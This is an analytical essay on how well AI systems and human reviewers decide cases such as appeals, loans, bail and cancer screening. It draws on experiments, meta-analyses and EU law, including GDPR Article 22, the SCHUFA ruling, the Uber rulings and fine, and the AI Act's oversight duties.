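No test can show that an appeal court was wrong in the way a biopsy can show that a doctor was. Posner and Saran (2025) faced this problem in *Judge AI*, when they gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes prosecution that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment used four versions of the case, varying how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Comparing versions that differ in only one of these factors shows whether that factor affects decisions.

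GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to take sympathy into account. Even when it acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude wrote at their request and they lightly edited.

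Anyone who thinks a judge should apply the law as written will conclude that the machine did better. Posner and Saran were less sure, because the machine resembled the students, whom few people would consider qualified to judge. Experienced judges may have learned when following a precedent would produce an injustice, in which case the machine's consistency is a beginner's mistake. Posner and Saran concluded that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have not settled in centuries.

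But the argument from experience assumes that what judges do after years on the bench is mostly wisdom, and there is plenty of evidence that some of it isn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which professional judges were swayed by irrelevant numbers, hindsight and the way a question was framed. Studies of asylum cases found extreme differences between the decisions of judges who had received their cases at random. The experiment with the sympathetic portrait of a war criminal can show that the portrait influenced judges, but not whether it did so for a good reason.

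Some legal questions have answers that most lawyers would accept. In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described another experiment on choice of law, the rules that determine which state's or country's law governs a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. This is evidence that models can apply a complicated rule well, but it does little to show whether they would depart from one when they should.

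Written reasons don't show how well a model decides either. A court's opinion is supposed to let others check the decision, but Posner pointed out that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. He said judges' public justifications also differ from how they actually decide. Models learn from those justifications, so they may write like judges without having learned how judges decide.

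### Why a good average is not enough

Even if a machine beats the experts on average, by a measure that everyone accepts, an organisation still needs to know how often it fails, on which cases, and whether the test resembled the work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how often models fail at tasks of different lengths. It gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length it completes four times in five.

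Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model early that year, at about an hour and its 80 per cent horizon at about 15 minutes. Later models can do far longer tasks, but the tasks they complete reliably are still shorter than those they complete half the time. Even an 80 per cent success rate means one failure in five. The imaginary lender's machine erred in fewer than one case in twenty, and that was enough to make some human review worthwhile.

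The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps in a decision. If a system gets each of ten steps right 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, it gets the whole decision right only about 60 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent overall, it must get each step right about 99.5 per cent of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the system never corrects its own mistakes.

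A low average error rate can hide failures on rare cases. Suppose that 20 of the lender's 10,000 applicants have irregular income from abroad, and the machine gets every one of them wrong. This raises its overall error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to miss. Showing that the machine handles these applicants well takes a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, if it makes no errors in *n* cases, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it errs on fewer than 1 per cent of these applicants, the lender would need about 300 of them in a row without a mistake, and at 20 in every 10,000, it would take about 150,000 applications to find that many.

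Conditions can also change between a tool's testing and its use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in studies of sentencing tools with more than 500 people, the tools ranked a person who reoffended as higher risk than one who did not in 57 to 75 per cent of pairs. The lower figure is only slightly better than guessing. They concluded that the evidence is too weak to predict how a given tool would perform outside the place where it was studied. Part of the problem is that most studies count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, so hiring more police officers can change a tool's apparent accuracy even if defendants behave the same way.

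Finally, a single model repeats its mistakes wherever it is used, as happens when lenders buy the same system. Ben-Michael and colleagues set up Llama 3 to always give the same answer to the same prompt, so any mistake about one combination of age, charge and record would be repeated for every defendant with that combination.

Uniformity also makes errors harder to find. Kleinberg and colleagues could estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released only because some judges were more lenient than others. If a single model decided every bail case in the city, there would be no lenient judges whose releases could provide that evidence. The court would have to create variation deliberately, by releasing a few people whom the model would have jailed.

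### What can be tested before the machine decides

Machine capability is easiest to measure when the right answer will become known whatever anyone decides, there are many cases, and people agree on what counts as an error. One example is whether a claimant's income is below the limit for a benefit, if the rule is clear and the records are good. Another is a diagnosis that a later test confirms or rules out for every patient in a study. For such questions, an organisation can run the machine alongside its staff for a year without using the machine's answers, compare both with the right answers, and then give the machine authority over the kinds of case where it has performed well enough.

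Decisions about credit, bail and hiring are harder to evaluate because the decision itself prevents some outcomes from being observed. An employer, for example, never sees how a rejected candidate would have worked. A lender can narrow this gap by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and accepting the losses in exchange for the information. A court can't reasonably do that with defendants it believes to be violent, so it relies on differences between judges or on calculations like those from Dane County. These methods give a range of possible error rates, and the court may have to decide how much authority to give the machine before that range is narrow.

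There is no agreed standard for what counts as an error in sentencing, damages and many appeals. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to study risk assessment partly because failing to appear in court is a fairly clear fact, unlike the legal correctness of an opinion. Researchers can still test parts of the work, such as whether a model cites real precedents, applies a stated rule properly and treats like cases alike. A model could pass all of those tests and still impose sentences that most people consider unjust. Testing it on more cases wouldn't resolve that, because the disagreement is about what makes a sentence good.

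When machines use force, their error rate can be impossible to measure even where everyone agrees on what an error is. Striking the wrong building is a mistake, but the situations in which a machine might do it are rare, differ from one another, and may include an enemy who is trying to deceive it. Before letting a system fire on its own, a commander would need to know that it will fail less than once in a thousand times. Simulations can reveal failures, but they can't establish that rate for a war that hasn't started.

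## Does adding a human reviewer improve the decision?

Many organisations show a reviewer the machine's answer and let the reviewer make the final decision, instead of dividing the cases between people and the machine, as under deferral. They hope the reviewer will keep the right answers and catch the wrong ones. In experiments, people usually do better with a machine's advice than without it. But if the machine alone is better than the person alone, the person with advice usually does worse than the machine alone.

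### A hundred experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. To compare tasks as different as spotting fake reviews and writing text, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. They called it synergy when people and AI together scored higher than the better of the two alone.

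Compared with the person or machine that did better alone, the combinations had an average *g* of −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination did about as well as the 41st percentile of the better party working alone. The combinations did much better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. This comparison with people matters most to an organisation that is not allowed to let a machine decide by itself. An organisation that is free to choose should look at the comparison with the better party, because it could have got better results by using that party alone and saved the cost of combining the two.

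The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One study in the review shows both patterns with the same experimental design. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. This hypothesis fits how most of the experiments worked, since in over 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output.

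Combining people and machines reduced performance on tasks where people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and improved it on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. A person who writes a report with a machine can supply the ideas and leave the routine passages to it. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each did the whole task, and then one answer had to be chosen over the other. Only three experiments divided the work between them in advance, too few to show whether that helps.

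*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people's ability to supervise AI, points out that the average loss does not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have meant that the problem was disappearing as AI improved. A later review by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), makes this less likely. It covered experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. Because the review accepted only peer-reviewed work, many of the systems tested must be older than those now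 in use. Still, it would take large errors to turn this average loss into a gain.

Part of the loss may come from how researchers run the experiments. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and were not told whether their answers were right. Only ten papers had conditions with such feedback. Synergy averaged 0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in the others, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with synergy averaging −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. An explanation may persuade people without helping them judge whether the machine is right, unless they can later learn whether it was.

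None of these studies varied feedback at random, so something else about the experiments could explain the difference. If Berger and colleagues are right, though, loan officers will find it hard to learn, because they get feedback only on the loans they approve, and often years later.

### How a reviewer goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Even a diligent officer can show it. He opens a file already marked "refuse", so he starts by looking for a reason to disagree instead of working out his own decision. If nothing obvious turns up, he stops. Vaccaro and colleagues describe people who treat an AI's suggestion as a strong guideline and don't seek or process more information. The recommendation also affects how he interprets what he finds. A three-month gap in the applicant's employment might otherwise have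 prompted a phone call, but now it looks like the explanation for the refusal.

Even an officer who doubts the system's refusal may find it easier to confirm it, because if he overrides it and the borrower defaults, the mistake is his. Evidence from bail courts suggests that this affects decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared similar cases with and without a recommendation. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges finding such decisions less risky for themselves when an algorithm supports them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, when they were under public scrutiny, and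 returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often did not make these judges more accurate.

The lender can calculate the cost of automation bias. Its machine gets 300 of the 2,000 hard files wrong. Suppose officers now see the machine's answer, accept some share of its errors, and never change a correct answer to a wrong one. The machine still decides the easy files alone and makes 160 errors there. Each error costs €1,000 and each review €20, as before.

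| Machine errors that officers accept | Errors left on hard files | Total errors | Total cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 160 | 320 | €360,000 |
| 70% | 210 | 370 | €410,000 |
| 87% | about 260 | about 420 | about €460,000 |
| 100% | 300 | 460 | €500,000 |

The first row matches what the officers achieved deciding the hard files without advice. At 70 per cent acceptance, review still saves €50,000 compared with leaving everything to the machine, but the lender would save another €50,000 by hiding the recommendation from the officers. Above about 87 per cent, review costs more than it saves.

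Officers also make the opposite error of overriding a machine that is right. Researchers call a general reluctance to follow machines "algorithm aversion". The machine gives 1,700 correct answers on the hard files. Officers who accept 70 per cent of its errors fix the other 90, but the first 40 fixes only cover the cost of their time. If officers also change 50 correct answers to wrong ones, just under 3 per cent of the 1,700, they cancel the benefit of the remaining 50 fixes.

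This danger grows as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. On the 8,000 easy files the machine makes 160 errors. Officers who caught 30 per cent of these would fix 48, but if they also wrongly overrode 1 per cent of the 7,840 correct answers, they would add 78 new errors. A lender that tells its staff to "challenge the machine more" could easily make its decisions worse, because becoming more suspicious doesn't make officers better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

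### Judges who overrule the score

Bail judges override algorithms often enough for economists to measure whether the overrides improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode about 12 per cent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations.

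A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which isn't a mistake in prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest scores. If more of her 80 than of the algorithm's 80 miss court or get arrested again, her overrides have made the decisions less accurate. The researchers had to estimate how defendants she jailed would have behaved if the algorithm had released them. They extrapolated from the records of judges with other release rates, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had relied on differences between judges.

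When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the usual rate, with the same number of people released.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in similar cases. They had about the same experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed from the others in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an address in another state. After hearing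 the case of someone who had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants. To tell which judges should have the last word, a court therefore has to look at what happened to the people they released, not at how often they overrode the algorithm.

The 90 per cent figure depends on the extrapolation. Without it, if one assumes either the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several methods of extrapolation and several definitions of misconduct, which makes the finding more credible, but it still depends on extrapolating.

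In the Dane County experiment, by contrast, the judge did better than the score, and the judge's overrides protected defendants from a tool that recommended cash bail too often. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points, from about 70 to 75 per cent of cases, and didn't change the judge's error rate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

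### When the advice discriminates

A reviewer who forecasts poorly might still be useful, because he could notice that a machine treats some groups unfairly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay money lent to them. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model, one that ignored gender and nationality and one that used both. The second kind strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

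The professionals then chose one "applicant" from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the person they chose performed well. Some worked alone, some saw the fair model's grades, and some saw the discriminatory model's. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of model had produced them, and warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the discriminatory model, they discriminated against both women and Italians.

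The professionals did not always follow the machine's advice, however. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The professionals ignored much of the useful advice, yet their choices still reflected its bias. Their own preferences affected their choices to the same extent whether they had either model's advice or none.

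This was an online exercise with small sums at stake, and a recruiter who meets candidates might behave differently. But interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that a real workplace could make matters worse. Those interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether its decisions had been right. An employer that wants its staff to correct discrimination has to tell them that this is their job. It also has to check the pattern of decisions itself, because nobody can see a pattern in one pair of applicants.

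### One radiologist or two

Breast screening in Sweden has produced the best evidence of a reviewer and a machine working well together. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes the MASAI trial, in which an AI system sorted examinations into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and also helped detect cancer. Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading.

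Earlier results from the trial, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed 44 per cent less reading work for radiologists and 29 per cent more cancers detected. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so a better test of the screening is how many cancers it misses. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

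HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The difference is too small to prove that AI reduced these cancers. The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was worse than screening without it by more than an agreed margin, and found that it was not. False alarms did not increase either. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups, according to epocrates, a clinical reference service.

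The radiologists in MASAI had a different task from the officer who confirms refusals. The machine mainly decided how much human attention each examination received, a form of deferral in which at least one radiologist still read every examination. The hospitals could cut the work because they had started with two readers, one of whom added little in easy cases. This arrangement fits a pattern in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, though that pattern comes from comparing different experiments and may have other causes.

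Screening also has an advantage over lending, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, whatever the radiologist decided. A hospital can therefore discover that its arrangement is failing. MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can match or improve on two radiologists while doing much less work. But because no group in the trial had the machine read mammograms alone, MASAI can't show whether the remaining radiologist improves the machine's results.

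AI does not help with every kind of checking. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only team* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams tried to reproduce published research. Teams with AI assistance had no measurable advantage over those without it and detected fewer major errors.

### Practice and time

A reviewer may also lose the skill that makes the review worthwhile, as Bradshaw and colleagues warned. Most experiments are too short to detect this loss, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their averages don't show how working with AI affects the skills people keep.

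The lender can at least calculate how much skill its officers can lose before their review stops being worthwhile. If years of confirming recommendations raised the officers' own error rate on hard files from 8 to 13 per cent, against the machine's 15, sending them these files would no longer save anything. The combined results would still look respectable while the machine worked well, so the lender might not notice the decline until the machine failed and the officers had to decide alone. If the officers regularly decided a random sample of files without seeing the recommendation, they would stay in practice and the lender could see whether their error rate was rising.

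A reviewer's time is easier to observe than his skill. An officer who confirms 300 refusals in an eight-hour day spends at most 96 seconds on each. If his time costs €40 an hour, each review costs about €1 instead of €20, and reviewing all 2,000 hard files costs about €2,100. The review then pays for itself if he catches three of the 300 errors and overturns no correct decisions. So a lender can find it worthwhile to keep a reviewer who misses 99 per cent of the machine's mistakes, especially if the lender also values having his name on the letter.

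A short review can still improve a decision. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, yet one in ten improved on the algorithm. But the applicant can't tell from the signature whether her loan officer does the same, and neither can the lender unless it checks the results. Records of the time spent on each file can reveal reviews that were too fast for anyone to have read the documents, but not whether the slower ones improved the decision.

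### What the reviewer is for

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm. Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies can do harm, because human oversight does not reliably protect people from an algorithm's mistakes. The policies give officials a false sense of security, so they scrutinise an algorithm less before adopting it. An agency can then use a flawed system and avoid responsibility for the damage by blaming the employee who approves each decision. On this view, if a program is too inaccurate to decide benefit claims alone, having a clerk approve its decisions does not justify using it.

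Green allowed that effective oversight might be a reasonable compromise between the benefits and risks of such systems, so his argument depends on whether oversight ever works. The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports him, as does the finding that nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm. The judge in Dane County and the radiologists in Sweden are evidence that people can sometimes help, but researchers established those successes using random assignment and thousands of cases. An agency that has appointed a reviewer without testing whether the reviewer helps has no such evidence, so Green's criticism fully applies to it.

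Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), replied that people in the loop serve several roles, and that each role needs its own design. The experiments in this section mostly test one role, correcting errors. A loan officer might also be there to hear an applicant's side of the story, to answer for the decision, or to keep the bank running when the software fails. To correct errors, he needs time, information the machine lacks, and feedback. To hear the applicant, he has to speak to her, which he can't do if he only sees a queue of refusals on a screen. To answer for the decision, he needs the power to stop using the system. To take over when the software fails, he needs regular practice at deciding alone.

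This reply weakens the case for removing the reviewer whenever he fails to improve accuracy. A bank could also use it to excuse an officer who catches no errors, by claiming that he is there to treat applicants with respect, even if he has never spoken to one. To prevent this, the bank would have to state his purpose before he starts work and then check whether he achieves it, by counting the errors he corrects or asking applicants whether anyone listened to them, depending on that purpose.

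## Which decisions does European Union law forbid a machine to make alone?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect a person, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the staff. A bank in the EU therefore can't divide decisions between its machine and its officers on cost alone. Two newer laws add to Article 22. The AI Act regulates the design and use of risky AI systems, and the Platform Work Directive protects people who get their work through apps such as Uber.

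### What Article 22 covers

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A French law of 1978 had already barred courts from judging a person's behaviour on the basis of an automated profile, and an EU directive of 1995 contained a forerunner of Article 22.

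A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example when an agency stops a benefit or a company cancels a contract. The preamble to the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. A film recommendation would normally fall outside the article because it has so little effect on the person who receives it.

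Article 22 does not require the effect to be bad. A lender might let its machine approve loans but send every proposed refusal to an officer. The approvals would still have legal effects, so strictly they need a justification too, although applicants who get their loans have little reason to complain.

"Solely" is the hardest word in Article 22 to interpret. If any human contact with the file were enough to avoid the article, a bank could escape it by paying someone to click "confirm". The EU's national privacy regulators, who now sit together on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), said in guidelines they revised in 2018 that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

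A machine may still make such a decision alone in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests;
- the person has given explicit consent.

The regulators read "necessary" strictly, so a company can't rely on the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work as well. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to sift them, but a bank with many loan officers would find it harder to argue that it needs software. Consent must also be free, and a driver who will lose his income unless he taps "agree" has hardly consented freely.

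When a company relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A right to an explanation supports these safeguards, since it is hard to contest a refusal without knowing the reason. A law that authorises such a decision must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

The exceptions therefore affect when the officer has to consider an application. Normally he must do so before the bank refuses it. Under an exception, the bank can send the refusal without him reading it, and he looks at the file only if the applicant asks. Applicants who don't ask, perhaps because they assume a person has already turned them down, get a decision made by the machine alone.

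### A ban or a right to object?

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids these decisions or only lets people object to them. Suppose a bank automates 10,000 loan decisions and 100 applicants object. If Article 22 only gives people a right to object, the bank has to involve an officer in just those 100 cases. If it is a prohibition, the bank needs an exception for all 10,000 before it sends out any decisions.

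The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right to object rather than a ban. It uses the word "right" and is in the chapter on individuals' rights, straight after the article on objecting to the use of one's data. EU legislators could have written an explicit ban, as they did in the directive on police data that they adopted together with the GDPR. That directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them.

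The structure of the article favours reading it as a prohibition. If machines could decide until somebody objected, the exception for explicit consent would have almost no purpose, because a person who has consented to an automated decision is unlikely to object to it. The right to demand human intervention would also largely repeat the right to object. And a right to object is of little use to people who don't know that a machine decided their case.

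The regulators had adopted the second reading in their guidelines. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, confirmed it on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). The Court held that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle and that a company can breach the article even if the person concerned never invokes it.

### When a score is the decision

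SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells that figure to banks and other companies. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the lending decisions.

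SCHUFA has no formal authority to refuse anyone a loan, but the German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The Court wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA's calculation would be preparation, and Article 22 would not apply to it. The bank would have to answer the applicant's questions, but it usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Two companies could then divide the work so that neither owed her the protection that a single company would owe her if it did everything.

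The ruling moves the legal test from formal authority towards real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense of those terms. A court now has to ask who or what controls the outcome, regardless of who signed the refusal. If the bank's officer refuses nearly everyone below a certain score because of the score, the decision was made before he saw the file, even if he sincerely believes he made it.

The Court did not specify what counts as "strongly". A high rate of agreement between the officers and the score proves little, as does a count of overrides. A better test would compare applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off, whose finances should be almost identical. If the bank refuses 20 per cent of those just above it and 95 per cent of those just below, the score must be causing most of that jump. If the refusal rate rises only from 20 to 25 per cent, the officers are giving weight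 to other things. A regulator could run this test on the bank's records without asking the officers how they reached their decisions.

### Symbolic review

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the other way to hide that a machine made a decision, in which a company's own employee reviews the decision but changes nothing. Drivers had sued Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, and the court ruled on their cases on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated some of the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud.

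Uber replied that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges did not, because nobody had given the drivers a chance to tell their side and Uber had not shown that its staff did enough to influence the result. The appeal court concluded that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, so the decisions legally counted as solely automated.

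If a driver had the burden of proving that a review was only a formality, he would nearly always lose, because he can't know what happened in an office in another country or how long an employee spent on his file. The court instead expected Uber to show what its reviewers had done, which gave companies a reason to keep evidence of real reviews, such as notes on what the reviewer checked and records of cases where the reviewer disagreed with the software.

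Applied to the woman who asked her bank for €15,000, the two courts' reasoning leads to roughly these answers:

| How the bank handles her application | Is the decision solely automated? |
|---|---|
| An officer reads the file and decides | No |
| An officer weighs a risk score with the rest of the file | No, unless he draws strongly on the score |
| Software recommends refusal and an officer confirms | Yes, if his confirmation is only symbolic |
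| Software refuses overnight unless an officer stops it | Probably, if nobody examined her file |
| Software refuses at once and nobody looks | Yes |

The bank officer who confirms 300 refusals a day is in the third row. He approves every decision, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the law may treat the decisions as if he had not been involved.

### The Uber fine

The largest case under Article 22 so far also concerns Uber drivers. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined the company €824,990,000 in a decision it made public on 21 August 2026. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, of €1.2 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

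The case began when 171 drivers in France complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which took their complaints to the French regulator, the CNIL. EU rules made the AP responsible for the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). The same complaint had already led to two Dutch decisions against Uber, including a €290 million fine in 2024 for unlawfully sending drivers' data to the United States.

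The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored how people drove and how passengers rated them. It suspended drivers for suspected fraud, for example when they seemed to take detours to raise the fare or to accept trips they didn't mean to complete. According to the EDPB's online summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the AP found that low ratings led to automatic temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation.

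The AP reasoned that losing an account significantly affects drivers, because they can no longer earn anything through Uber, and that no person had considered their cases beforehand. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. The AP also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about its automated decisions. Uber violated the GDPR by letting software score and remove drivers on its own without meeting the conditions for an exception. As Rijo points out, the GDPR did not forbid the scoring or the removals themselves.

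Uber disputes part of the facts. Stanciuc reports that Uber said the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. If Uber is right about the permanent deactivations, a court would still have to examine whether the people who reviewed them had any influence, as the Amsterdam judges did in 2023. Uber's reported defence of the temporary suspensions concerns their length, which raises the separate issue of how seriously they affected drivers. A few hours without work may not affect a driver as seriously as losing a contract, but a week without pay could leave him unable to pay his rent.

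Regulators may fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for such violations. Uber's 2025 turnover was about €44.5 billion, so Rijo puts the maximum fine at roughly €1.78 billion. The AP imposed a little under half of that, and didn't divide the fine between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers. The AP says Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and the EDPB noted in October 2026 that there was no final court decision, so it isn't yet clear whether the courts will agree with how the AP applied Article 22.

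### The AI Act's supervisors

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, including credit scoring, hiring and dismissal, access to public benefits, and several kinds of police and border work. It sets requirements for the systems used in these areas and for the people who supervise them, but usually leaves open whether a person must approve each decision.

Article 14 requires developers to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The article names automation bias and requires developers to enable supervisors to remain aware of it.

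Awareness is a modest goal, since warnings achieved little when the Joint Research Centre tested them on recruiters and bankers. Whether oversight works will depend more on Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers. A bank that uses a high-risk system must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A bank that gives an officer 96 seconds per file and no permission to phone the applicant would probably fall short of these requirements, although the Act doesn't set a minimum review time.

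A lender could let its software refuse loans on its own and still meet both articles if a trained supervisor watches the results and can stop the system. The AI Act generally accepts this arrangement, known as a human on the loop. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, so the lender must also either qualify for an exception or have an officer with real influence over each refusal.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them would accept 30 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, only 9 per cent of false matches would get past both. The second check probably helps less than that in practice, because both people see the same picture and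 the same match suggested by the machine. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border control and asylum work where legislators consider it disproportionate. Even then, the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the basis of the system's output.

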